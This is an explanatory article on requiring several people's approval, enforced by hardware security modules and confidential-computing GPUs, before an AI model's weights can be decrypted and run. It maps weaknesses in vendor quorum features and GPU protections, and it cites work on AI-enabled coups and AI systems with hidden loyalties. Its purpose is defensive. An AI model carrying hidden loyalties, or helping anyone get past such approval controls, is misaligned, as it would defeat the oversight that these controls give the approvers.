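# Requiring several people's approval in hardware before an AI model can run: hardware security modules and confidential-computing GPUs

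## Why make the use of an AI model depend on several people, and why enforce it in hardware?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. To answer a user's question, a computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through the weights, which is called inference. A large model's file is hundreds of gigabytes, sometimes more than a terabyte, and inference at a useful speed requires GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing.

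Some organisations already prevent one person from acting alone with things that could do great harm. A bank may split its vault combination between two employees, and a nuclear missile crew needs two officers to launch. An AI model could be protected in the same way, by encrypting its weights on disk and releasing the key only when a set number of named people had agreed. Hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep their keys, already support such rules. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can decrypt weights inside a protected region that the machine's own administrator is not supposed to be able to read. The engineering question is whether the two together can stop the person who runs the machines from bypassing the approval rule.

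### What a readable copy of the weights allows

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights from theft and identified only two other things a thief needs. The first is computing power for inference, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. The second is the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. By comparison, RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Those prices are two years old, but the point is that training a model costs far more than running it.

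Someone who runs the servers doesn't need to steal the model, because administrator rights and usually physical access already give them both the weights file and the GPUs. If the file is readable, the operator can run the model at any time, for any purpose, without anyone else knowing. Logging, usage rules and request filters are separate programs that the operator can leave out. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights, but an operator who can edit the weights can train it away.

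A customer may also ask for a model that rarely refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on a freedom-of-information lawsuit to report that the US military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request may be innocent, since an assistant that refuses every question about weapons is not much use to an army. Still, it means that the model's refusals are a poor check on the army. Military use is already routine. On 31 August 2026 defence officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes the military version of ChatGPT as a day-to-day assistant, a much more limited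 role than commanding troops.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a much worse case. Anyone who wanted to seize a country by force has so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, who could refuse. If AI systems become able to do that work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power without them. The paper warns about AI systems built to be loyal to a leader personally, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Its argument rests on forecasts of what more capable systems would make possible.

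Requiring a quorum to run the model mainly addresses exclusive access, because the leader again needs the cooperation of people who can refuse. It does very little about hidden loyalties, since five honest approvers could all agree to start a model that somebody had tampered with during training.

### One server and five approvers

As a running example, suppose a 400 GB model runs on a single server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Split evenly, the weights take up 50 GB on each GPU, leaving most of its memory free for the conversations in progress. Five approvers work in separate institutions, such as the company that trained the model, a court, a parliamentary committee, an audit office and a ministry. The model may run only if at least three of them agree.

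A quorum, or M-of-N rule, requires at least M of N named approvers to agree before something goes ahead. A company whose cheques need the signatures of two of its four directors has a 2-of-4 rule. An M-of-N rule tolerates up to M − 1 dishonest approvers and up to N − M absent ones, and N − M + 1 refusals block a request. For a 3-of-5 rule, those numbers are two, two and three. A 5-of-5 rule would tolerate four dishonest approvers, but a single absence would block every request.

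The calculation assumes that the approvers decide independently, which is why the approvers in the example come from separate institutions. If the approvers are five officials who answer to one minister, the rule is closer to 1-of-1, even if the hardware requires several approvals.

The adversary is the operator, alone or with up to two corrupt approvers. The operator can reboot the server, replace its software, copy every file on it, read and delay its network traffic, and open the case. Corrupt approvers hand over whatever they have, including passwords, smart cards and signatures. The operator wants to run the model without a third approver's agreement. If a third approver does agree, that counts as consent under the rule, even if they were bribed or threatened.

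Most of the existing work addresses a different opponent. RAND's study dealt with outsiders and disloyal employees who want to copy the weights out of a building. The third of its five security levels calls for several people, one of them a senior executive, to approve each authorised copy of the full weights, and it limits who can make copies to 20 people. Ordinary inference stays open to the public through a narrow interface. A quorum on use would instead require several people's approval to run the model at all, including on the machine where it belongs.

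Requiring several people's approval protects a model only if the operator does not already have a readable copy of the weights. As RAND observed, comprehensive security does not help if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

### Why an ordinary program cannot do the counting

An administrator can change or replace any program on the machine, including one that checks for approvals before starting the model. Even with the check in place, the weights are readable in the server's memory while the model runs, so the administrator can copy them and load them into software that has no check.

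RAND's rule that at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code has a milder form of the same problem. RAND warned that such a rule fails if the system has a "force submit" feature or if someone can access the files directly. An operator in the sense used above can nearly always access them directly. For its fourth security level, meant to defend against attacks by capable states, RAND did not rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points and asked for the critical protections to be in hardware.

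### The parts of a hardware gate

**Encryption at rest** means storing a file so that it is unreadable without the key. A thief who takes the disks from the example server gets 400 GB of data but cannot read it. The protection ends when the model starts, because GPUs cannot compute on encrypted weights at any practical speed. Software has to decrypt the weights first, and on an ordinary machine they stay readable in memory for as long as the model runs.

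A **data key** encrypts the weights, and a **wrapping key** encrypts the data key. The operator can safely keep the wrapped data key on the same disk as the model, because a thief who takes the disk still needs the wrapping key. At the 256-bit strength that RAND recommends, the data key is only 32 bytes long. The device that guards the wrapping key therefore never has to handle the 400 GB of weights, and when the owner changes the wrapping key, only those 32 bytes need encrypting again.

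**A hardware security module (HSM)** is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. A bank's HSM, for instance, can check a customer's PIN without any employee seeing the key. In the example, the HSM holds the wrapping key, uses it to decrypt the wrapped data key, and returns the data key in readable form. The owner can configure the HSM to require several people's credentials before it performs certain operations. However, the HSM cannot control the data key after releasing it, so if the key goes to an ordinary server, the operator can save it and never need the approvers again.

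**A trusted execution environment (TEE)** is meant to be a safe place for the key. It is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's own administrator should be unable to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. On an ordinary server, an administrator can dump a running program's memory to a file and search it for the key. With a TEE, the same dump should contain only ciphertext. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual computer that runs inside a TEE, and some GPUs can extend the protection to their own memory.

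In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST with a co-author from Intel, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) build a working prototype around an encrypted AI model. They write that the key does not appear in plain form outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) "under normal operation", on a platform that is patched and attested. That assurance does not cover an operator who has the server on a workbench and can tamper with the hardware.

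**Attestation** is how someone at a distance finds out what is running inside the TEE. When the software loads, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the code and settings. It then signs the measurement with a key rooted in the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. Suppose the operator adds one line to the inference program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The fingerprint comes out different, the signed report carries the different value, and whoever checks the report can withhold the data key. (In AI governance the word also covers written assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which have no signed hardware measurement behind them.)

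A **key broker** checks the attestation and then hands over the decryption key, a step called key release. In the prototype of Bartock and colleagues, the program inside the TEE first generates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The broker compares the attested values with a stored list. If they match, it fetches the decryption key from a separate key-management system and encrypts it with the public key, so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

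In that workflow, the key is released once the machine proves what it is running, without anyone approving the release. A single administrator name and password also configure the prototype's broker. This design is reasonable for a company protecting its own model from a cloud provider, because the company sets the policy and the provider runs the machine. Here the threat is the operator, who could decide which software counts as approved if they held that password. Someone the operator can't control must therefore set the release policy, or setting it must require the same three-of-five approval as releasing the key.

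### Two moments at which to ask for consent

It is simpler to require approval when the data key is released. The NIST prototype could accommodate such a rule because its key-management system applies its own release policy, separate from the broker's. The server starts the approved software, its attestation passes, three of the five approvers agree, and the data key goes into the TEE, where the software decrypts the 400 GB and spreads it over the eight GPUs. The model then runs until someone shuts the server down or it restarts, which could be weeks later. The approvers have consented only to particular software running on a particular machine, and not to any of the questions the operator puts to the model. A model started up to sort invoices could be drafting arrest lists days later if the approved software lets such requests through.

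The software inside the TEE could also require approval for each use, processing a request only if it came with valid signatures from three approvers. The HSM can't count these signatures because it handles keys and doesn't receive users' requests, so the program that holds the weights has to count them. This program is still ordinary software, but the operator cannot alter it without changing its measurement and losing access to the key the next time the server starts.

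Requiring approval for each use gives the approvers far more control but takes far more of their time. A server that handled one request per second would need 86,400 decisions a day from each of three people, which is too many to make carefully. A workable version would have to let approvers sign for something larger than a single request, such as a purpose, a user or a fixed number of requests.

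## What do the quorum features of hardware security modules control?

Several HSM makers offer M-of-N approval, but they apply it to different operations. For the example server, the operation that matters most is recovering the data key with the wrapping key. If the quorum doesn't cover this operation, anyone with an ordinary login can get the data key without anyone else's approval.

### Administration and use

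An HSM usually has two kinds of account. Administrators, whom some vendors call crypto officers, create and delete accounts and reset passwords. Crypto users, which are often programs, encrypt, decrypt and sign data. A quorum on administration stops a single administrator from acting alone, for example to add an account. A quorum on use stops the device from using a particular key until enough approvers agree.

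Banks mostly need the quorum on administration. Their HSMs check PINs all day, so people could not approve each check, but changes to the list of people with access are rare and dangerous enough to justify requiring two or three signatures. An AI model mostly needs the quorum on key use. The HSM may use the wrapping key only once in several weeks, when the server starts, and that one operation recovers the key that decrypts the whole model. An HSM with a strict quorum on administration and none on use would recover that data key for any program that had the right password.

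HSMs also have two commands that could recover the data key, and a quorum on one may not cover the other. Decrypting returns the data key to the calling program. Unwrapping does the same calculation but keeps the result inside the device as a new key, which the program can use but not read. Each key has separate permissions for decrypting and unwrapping.

### A login secret split among several people

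Thales' Luna HSM can require several people to be present for a login. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, the HSM generates a secret for each role when the owner sets it up, and writes it onto PED keys, small physical keys that plug into a keypad called a PIN Entry Device. The owner can put the whole secret on one PED key, or split it into as many as 16 parts and choose how many a login requires.

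At login, the HSM prompts for the PED keys one after another. It checks that the part on each key belongs to the right secret and that nobody has already presented the same part, or a copy of it, during this attempt. Once it has enough parts, it rebuilds the secret and grants access to the role.

The three people who bring their PED keys therefore approve only a login. They don't see what the role does afterwards, and a program using that login can use the wrapping key any number of times. Thales later added a separate authorisation for each key, but it uses a password, so "no multifactor quorum options are possible", according to Thales' *Per-Key Authorization API*. A program sends the password once, and the key stays usable in that session until the program logs out, closes the session or withdraws the authorisation. Thales does not support limiting the authorisation by time or number of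 uses. It built the feature for the EU's rules on electronic signatures, which require one person to have sole control of a signing key, whereas a quorum requires several people to share control.

The cloning domain, a secret that lets a Luna HSM copy keys to another Luna device for backup, needs the same protection as the login secret. If one person held the whole cloning secret and could also log in, they could copy the wrapping key to a second HSM that they had set up without a quorum. It would be an easy mistake to split the login secret but leave the cloning secret on a single PED key.

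PED keys can also be copied. The check against copies prevents anyone from presenting the same part twice in a single attempt, but an operator who had secretly copied three different parts during an earlier login would have everything the HSM requires.

### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the standard way to split a secret so that any M of N parts can rebuild it. Thales doesn't name its method, but its description fits Shamir's.

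For a 3-of-5 rule, the owner hides the secret in a parabola and gives each of the five approvers one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many pass through any two, so recovering the secret takes at least three approvers.

Suppose the secret is the number 11. The owner picks two more numbers at random, here 7 and 3, and writes down

f(x) = 11 + 7x + 3x².

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing every result by 17 and keeping only the remainder. The five approvers get the values of f at x = 1 to 5:

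| Approver (x) | 11 + 7x + 3x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 59 | 8 |
| 4 | 87 | 2 |
| 5 | 121 | 2 |

Approvers 4 and 5 happen to have the same share. It does no harm, because their points lie at different values of x.

The secret is f(0), the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis. To find it, each participating approver's share gets a multiplier that depends only on who is taking part. For each of the other participants, divide that participant's number by the difference between that number and the approver's own, then multiply the results together. If approvers 1, 2 and 3 take part, approver 1's multiplier is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. The same rule gives −3 for approver 2 and 1 for approver 3. Then

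3 × 4 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 8 = 12 − 9 + 8 = 11.

Any other three approvers would also work. For example, approvers 3, 4 and 5 have the multipliers 10, −15 and 6, which give 80 − 30 + 12 = 62, and 62 leaves a remainder of 11.

Suppose that approvers 1 and 2 are corrupt and pool their shares. They can calculate 3 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 3, so they know that the secret is 3 plus the third approver's share, modulo 17. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing about the secret. A faster computer would not help them. A real system works the same way with numbers as long as the key, which is 256 bits for the data key.

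Splitting a secret stops protecting it once the shares are combined, because anyone who sees the result can keep it. Luna limits this risk by combining the shares inside the HSM, where the secret only opens a login. Splitting the data key itself among the five approvers and combining three shares on a laptop would be much worse, because it would give the laptop's owner the key to the weights.

### Threshold cryptography

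In threshold cryptography, each approver uses their own share of the key to do part of the calculation, and someone combines the partial results into the answer without ever having the whole key.

It works because the multipliers above also work on exponents. In a common type of public-key encryption, the ciphertext contains a number c, and decrypting requires c raised to the power of the secret key. With the secret 11 and, for the sake of small numbers, c = 2, the answer is 2¹¹ = 2048. Approver 1 has the share 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Approver 2 calculates 2³ = 8, and approver 3 calculates 2⁸ = 256. Whoever collects the three results applies the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 as powers:

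16³ ÷ 8³ × 256 = 4096 ÷ 512 × 256 = 2048.

Nobody has computed 11 along the way. With numbers this small, an onlooker could work back from 256 to the share 8, but real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which there is no known practical way to do this. The approvers can also generate their shares jointly at the start, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

To enforce a quorum on a key, the HSM products discussed here instead keep the key whole inside the device and count approvals in firmware (the software built into the device). Neither design is plainly better for protecting the weights. With threshold decryption, no administrator can lower the quorum by changing a setting, and a thief who broke into one approver's device would get only one share. But any three approvers could decrypt the wrapped data key in private, on their own computers, with no log and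 with nobody able to block them. With an HSM that checks signatures, three corrupt approvers would also need access to the device.

Changing the approvers is also harder with shares. When the audit office replaces its representative, an HSM can delete one public key and add another. With shares, the departing representative can keep a copy of the old share, and three old shares can still decrypt whatever the owner encrypted under the split key. The owner can issue new shares and ask everyone to destroy the old ones, but can't check that they did.

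Threshold cryptography also protects only the decryption key. Combining the partial results produces the complete data key in readable form, so that step still has to happen somewhere the operator can't see.

### Signed approvals in AWS CloudHSM

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out HSMs in its data centres under the name CloudHSM. Each approver signs requests with their own private key instead of sharing a secret, and the HSM checks the signatures against the public keys it stores.

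According to AWS, an administrator using the older command-line tool logs in and asks the HSM for a quorum token, a small file with an ID number. Other administrators sign the file on their own computers. The first administrator gathers the signatures into an approval file and sends it to the HSM, which checks the signatures. The administrator can then carry out one operation, which uses up the token. Logging out or losing the connection also invalidates the token. Quorum approval applies to creating users, deleting users and changing another user's password.

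The signatures can approve a general type of operation without specifying the exact action. In AWS's example, the token lists its ID, the name of the officer who requested it and the service number 3, which stands for user management in general. It has no field for the account affected. An officer could tell colleagues that a new employee needed an account, collect their signatures, and use them to delete someone else's account.

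The newer tool, CloudHSM CLI, can also require a quorum for some operations on individual keys. AWS sorts these operations into two lists. "Key management" covers wrapping, unwrapping, sharing and unsharing a key, and changing its attributes, which include its permissions. "Key usage" covers only signing. Decrypting is on neither list. Before the quorum was available for signing, a customer asked on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, for M-of-N approval of signing and encrypting, and the CloudHSM team replied that it was working on capabilities that would let customers build quorums into their own applications.

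The owner sets a separate quorum value, up to eight, for each list when creating a key. One example in AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI* creates a key with four users, a management quorum of four, a usage quorum of two, and permission to encrypt and decrypt. Going by AWS's list of operations, decrypting with this key takes no approval beyond the user's own login, though most people would read the example to mean that it takes two.

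The owner also has to share the key with enough crypto users to make up the quorum, which makes the problem worse. According to another answer on AWS re:Post, those users can use the key in cryptographic functions, though not delete, export or share it. So if the wrapping key in the example had five users and permission to decrypt, any one of them could recover the data key alone, even though the owner had set a quorum of three.

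The solution is to create the wrapping key with permission to unwrap but not to decrypt, and to set the management quorum to three. Unwrapping the data key then takes three approvals, and so does changing the wrapping key's attributes later, including to allow decryption.

A gap seems to remain because, on AWS, whoever generates, imports or unwraps a key sets its quorum values. The person who unwraps the data key therefore also chooses the quorum on the new copy. An operator who had honestly collected three approvals for the unwrapping might set that quorum low enough to export the data key without asking anyone again. To prevent this, the approvers would need to see the full command before signing.

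The quorum on administration also has to stay in place. An administrator becomes an approver by logging in and registering a public key, as described in AWS's *Register a user's token-sign quorum strategy using CloudHSM CLI*. An administrator who could reset passwords without others' approval could therefore reset a colleague's, log in as that colleague and register a new signing key. Doing this to two colleagues would give the attacker three votes, including their own. Requiring a quorum for password changes prevents this. AWS also cancels an approver's registration when the password changes on an account with multi-factor login, but the attacker could register again.

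Someone also has to turn the quorum on. In the older tool, any crypto officer can set the first value, even one who has not registered a signing key, according to AWS's *Using quorum authentication for crypto officers*. After that, changing the value takes as many approvals as the current value. If the value is three, three approvers can lower it, and the lower number applies to every later request, so approving that change is a much bigger step than approving a single start of the model.

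### Rules attached to a single key

The Swiss HSM maker Securosys attaches the approval rule to the key itself, through a feature called Smart Key Attributes (SKA). This comes closest to what is needed for the weights. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* gives each key up to four rules. The "use" rule covers signing, decrypting and unwrapping. The others set who may modify the policy, block the key in an emergency and unblock it.

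A rule consists of groups of approvers, each with its own quorum. Groups joined by AND must all reach their quorum. The owner can also write alternatives joined by OR, any of which is enough. (Securosys calls these alternatives tokens, but they are unrelated to the token files that AWS's administrators sign.) One of Securosys's examples requires one of seven board members and three of six security officers to agree before the HSM decrypts anything. For the model, the owner might require one approval from the court or the parliamentary committee and two from among the company, the audit office and the ministry, so that the last three couldn't start the model by themselves.

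OR needs more caution, since a rule is only as strict as its easiest alternative. If the owner added an emergency alternative that let one on-call engineer unlock the key, an operator who was that engineer, or could pressure them, would not need the five approvers' approval.

Each alternative can have a time lock and a time-out, both counted from the creation of the request. With a time lock of two hours, the HSM will not act for two hours even if all five approvers sign at once, so an approver who suspects a problem has time to get the key blocked. With a time-out of one day, approvals expire a day after the request is created. A time-out of zero means no limit, so an operator could collect three approvals and use them later, when the approvers would no longer agree.

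In the example, a reasonable policy would require approval from three of the five people to use the key and from four to change the policy. The threshold for blocking the key is harder to choose. If any one approver can block it, a single obstinate or corrupt approver can keep the model switched off by blocking the key again each time the others unblock it. Requiring two approvers to block it would be a compromise, although two corrupt approvers could still keep the model off.

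An empty rule lets anyone perform the operation without conditions, so if the owner fills in the "use" rule but leaves "modify" blank, the operator can rewrite the "use" rule. The owner must also choose SKA when creating the key, because Securosys does not allow adding it to an existing key. An owner who wants to name the approvers later has to start with an empty policy, which permits everything until it is replaced. The owner should therefore finish the policy before encrypting any weights under the key.

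Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy* applies one rule to a whole group of keys in Data Security Manager, its key-management product. The rules can name particular people or programs, again joined by AND or OR. By default, ordinary use of the keys does not necessarily require quorum approval. An option extends the requirement to all cryptographic operations in the group. Fortanix attaches a warning to it, presumably because a customer who turned it on by accident would need approvals for every encryption. This option is the right setting for a group that contains only the wrapping key.

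Fortanix always requires a quorum for changes to the policy, and the approvers named in the old version must approve the new one. Adding users to the group does not require approval. The policy can also accept any three of the group's administrators without naming them. If an operator could add two associates as administrators, the three of them would make a quorum. Naming the five approvers individually prevents that.

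Customers can also run small programs, called plugins, inside the Fortanix product. Adding or changing a plugin requires a quorum, but an installed plugin does not enforce the quorum on the keys unless its code explicitly requests approval. Three approvers might accept a plugin that makes backups and unknowingly allow unlimited use of the wrapping key.

### What an approver sees and signs

In a Luna login, the approvers see a keypad and a request for a PED key. In the older AWS tool, they sign for a class of operations, while Securosys's approvers sign something much more specific.

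In Securosys' *Sign with an SKA Key*, a business application sends a document for signature to a program called the Transaction Security Broker. The broker looks up the key's policy and creates a task for every approver named in it. An app on each approver's phone fetches the task, shows it and asks for a decision. If the approver agrees, the app signs a block of data with the approver's private key. When the broker has enough of these signatures, it passes the request to the HSM, which independently checks them against the policy before using the key. An operator in control of the broker could therefore lose or delay approvals but could not forge them.

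The block of data in Securosys's tutorial is encoded and decodes to the name of the key, the document and a time stamp. The approver's signature is therefore valid for that document, with that key, at about that time. This assumes that the app displays the block's contents. If it showed a description written by the broker instead, the operator could describe one thing and have the approvers sign another.

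If a request to decrypt the model's data key follows the same pattern, the document is the wrapped data key, a short string of random-looking bytes that is identical every time the server starts. The approvers can see which key the operator wants to use, but not which machine will receive the data key, what software is running there or what the operator intends to do with the model.

The result of a decryption request also goes back through the broker. According to Securosys's tutorial, the reply contains the decrypted payload, which here would be the data key in readable form. An operator who runs the broker could save the key after a single round of approvals. Unwrapping avoids this by keeping the data key inside the HSM. But the key then has to travel from the HSM to the GPU server in a form that only the right software can open, and the approvers' signatures have to cover that destination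 too.

This protection also depends on the approvers keeping their private keys to themselves. The HSM identifies an approver only by a key pair and, as Securosys' *Approvers* explains, does not check where the private key is or how well its owner protects it. The key might be in a phone's secure chip, in a file on a laptop, or in an automated program that signs whatever passes certain checks. Securosys recommends its phone app for most users. The app gets its keys from a central service, in which the HSM generates the approver's key pair and the broker keeps a wrapped backup copy. This is sensible for a company whose staff lose their phones, but in the example it would put backups of all five approvers' keys on a server that the operator might run. Securosys warns that the broker could become a single point of failure and advises protecting the backup key with its own quorum. Five institutions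 that don't trust the operator would do better to generate their own keys and register only the public keys.

The products compare as follows. The fourth column is the one that decides whether a product could guard the data key.

| Product | What approvers provide | Quorum on administration | Quorum on decrypting or unwrapping | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales Luna, split login | PED keys holding parts of a secret | Yes, through the administrator's login | Only on the login that precedes it | Everything the role does until it logs out |
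| Thales Luna, per-key authorisation | A password | No | No | Use of one key for a session |
| AWS CloudHSM, older tool | Signatures on a quorum token | Yes: creating and deleting users, changing passwords | No | One operation of a general type |
| AWS CloudHSM CLI | Signatures on a quorum token | Yes, with more operations | Unwrapping yes, decrypting not listed | One operation that the quorum covers |
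| Securosys Smart Key Attributes | Signatures on the request | Covers changes to the key's policy | Yes, both | One request, within its time limits |
| Fortanix group policy | Approval in the product, optionally with a security key | Covers policy changes, not adding users | Yes, if the owner selects cryptographic operations | One request |

### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

Buyers of HSMs usually ask for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which NIST published in 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a programme that NIST runs with Canada's cyber-security agency reviews the results and issues the certificate. The standard has four levels. At Level 3, which is typical of HSMs, the device must identify each operator individually and erase its unprotected keys if someone opens its covers.

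The standard does not require a quorum to use keys. Its rules on split knowledge, in which people enter a key in several parts so that none of them knows all of it, cover how the key gets into the device. An HSM that lets one person decrypt everything can therefore hold a Level 3 certificate. Each certificate comes with a public document called a security policy, which lists the module's roles, services and methods of authenticating operators. If a vendor includes its M-of-N login there as an authentication method, the laboratory has examined it to that extent. A buyer who cares about the quorum should look for it in that document, because the certificate's level does not show whether the module has one.

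Validation also applies to particular versions of the hardware and firmware, in particular settings. It doesn't show whether the owner has left the "modify" rule blank or given the wrapping key permission to decrypt. It covers only what is inside the module's boundary, so an approver's phone, or software on another server that collects the approvals, would need a separate assessment.

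## How can weights be locked so that only approved software on a genuine GPU can open them?

An HSM can withhold the data key until enough people approve, but the key and the weights still have to reach a server that the operator runs. The weights go from the disk to the server's main memory, then over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPUs, into the GPUs' own memory. With eight GPUs, data also travels between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. The operator could try to read the weights or the key at any of those points.

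NVIDIA released a confidential mode for its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) in 2023 and later extended it to Blackwell, the generation that includes the example server's B200s. NVIDIA has published overviews and part of the driver code, but the GPU's firmware is closed, and so is much of the software that moves data to the GPU. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They modified the open parts of the driver to record what passed through, scanned the GPU's control registers, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100, so their measurements don't cover Blackwell or several GPUs working together.

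### From the disk into the server's memory

The GPU's protection works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which requires Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the private memory of each of these virtual machines with a separate temporary key.

The inference software, NVIDIA's driver and the data key are all inside this virtual machine, so an attacker who broke into it would get the weights even if the GPU's protection held. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers that found flaws in Intel's or AMD's technology, which the companies have had to fix with updates.

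A disk cannot write directly into private memory, so it delivers the weights file to a staging buffer (NVIDIA also calls it a bounce buffer), which is ordinary memory that the operator can read. The file is still encrypted with the data key there, so the operator learns nothing new. The software in the virtual machine then copies the file into private memory and decrypts it.

### Inside the GPU

Whoever sets up the server switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. As the GPU starts, each component checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware, so the operator can't install their own firmware. The signature doesn't show that the firmware is up to date, so whoever releases the data key also has to check the version.

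The GPU then reserves most of its memory as a protected region. Normally an administrator can read GPU memory and change the GPU's settings over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall on the chip blocks access to the protected region and to most of the settings. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million addresses in the range through which a server normally controls an H100. About 8% returned data with confidential mode off, and only 1,042 (0.02%) did with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 addresses do, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain them. The test only read the addresses, so it doesn't show whether an operator could write to them.

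The GPU's hardware also stops a computing unit that has used protected memory from reading or writing anywhere else. Data leaves the protected region through separate circuits called copy engines, which encrypt it on the way out. A program running on the GPU therefore can't write the weights directly to unprotected memory.

However, the weights in the protected region are not encrypted, because the GPU has to calculate with them. Firewalls control access to them, whereas the CPU encrypts its memory. On an H100 or B200, the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to read them directly. Gu and colleagues leave that attack out of their analysis because it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips sit outside the package, encrypts the traffic to them, according to release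 notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The notes mention no such encryption for the B200.

### Crossing from the CPU to the GPU

An operator with physical access could attach a probe to the PCIe connection. To protect the data there, the driver in the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU first carry out a handshake under an industry standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which gives them a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, and 32 of them protect transfers through the copy engines, with different keys for each direction.

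In the example, each GPU receives 50 GB of weights. The software in the virtual machine has already decrypted them with the data key. It encrypts them again, block by block, with a key from this session and puts the encrypted blocks in the staging buffer. A copy engine fetches the blocks, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the GPU's protected memory. The data key never goes to the GPU. Each channel also numbers its messages, so if the operator captures a block and sends it again, the GPU rejects it.

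The public evidence for this step is incomplete because the software that handles these bulk transfers is a closed-source part of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the copy engines' keys and call a standard encryption library, which is consistent with encrypting the weights. They still rated the protection of this path as unknown and described their account of it as "reasoned speculation".

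Gu and colleagues found several leaks on the paths they could examine. When the driver sends a command to the GPU, it encrypts the command but leaves the headers and queue positions readable. An operator could see when commands are sent, and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder some of them by changing the queue positions. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. None of these leaks exposes the weights. The researchers reported all of them to NVIDIA.

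### Protecting eight GPUs together

NVIDIA's first release of confidential mode allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. An H100 of the kind Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory, so the 400 GB model in the example would fill five of them, leaving no memory for processing requests. In this mode the GPU also blocks other GPUs from reading its protected memory over NVLink, according to slides from a 2023 NVIDIA talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*.

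NVIDIA next added a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

GPUs that share a model each keep their own part of the weights and mostly send one another intermediate results. An operator who tapped the links would therefore see traces of users' conversations more readily than the weights. However, much of the calculation is multiplication by the weights, so someone who recorded enough inputs and outputs of the same step could in principle solve for the weights. Some software may also copy weights from one GPU to another while loading the model.

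According to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, Protected PCIe also could not replace its session keys while the virtual machine was running. Each copy engine has a limited supply of message numbers, and when they run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA's solution was to restart the virtual machine. If the data key needs three approvals at every start, each of these restarts would need three approvals too.

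Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes described a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. Later in the forum thread, a user reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300.

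Confidential mode can now protect several GPUs together, though some papers published in 2026 still say it can't. It couldn't in the first Hopper release or on Blackwell in August 2025. The test server that Gu and colleagues used couldn't do it either, but their appendix describes Protected PCIe and the encrypted links then expected in Blackwell. Blackwell's link encryption still lacks an independent test, and the evidence for it comes from NVIDIA and its customers.

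NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, part of its design for running confidential software in containers, requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. This would be inconvenient for a cloud company that wanted to rent the eight GPUs to different customers, but it suits the example because the operator can't keep one GPU in ordinary mode beside the model.

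A scheme called Trusted I/O is also due to replace the staging buffer. It would let a GPU that has passed its checks read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic. Software would no longer have to encrypt each transfer separately, which would lower the risk of missing one. Trusted I/O needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system. According to Gu and colleagues, the first parts reached the Linux kernel in February 2026, but NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

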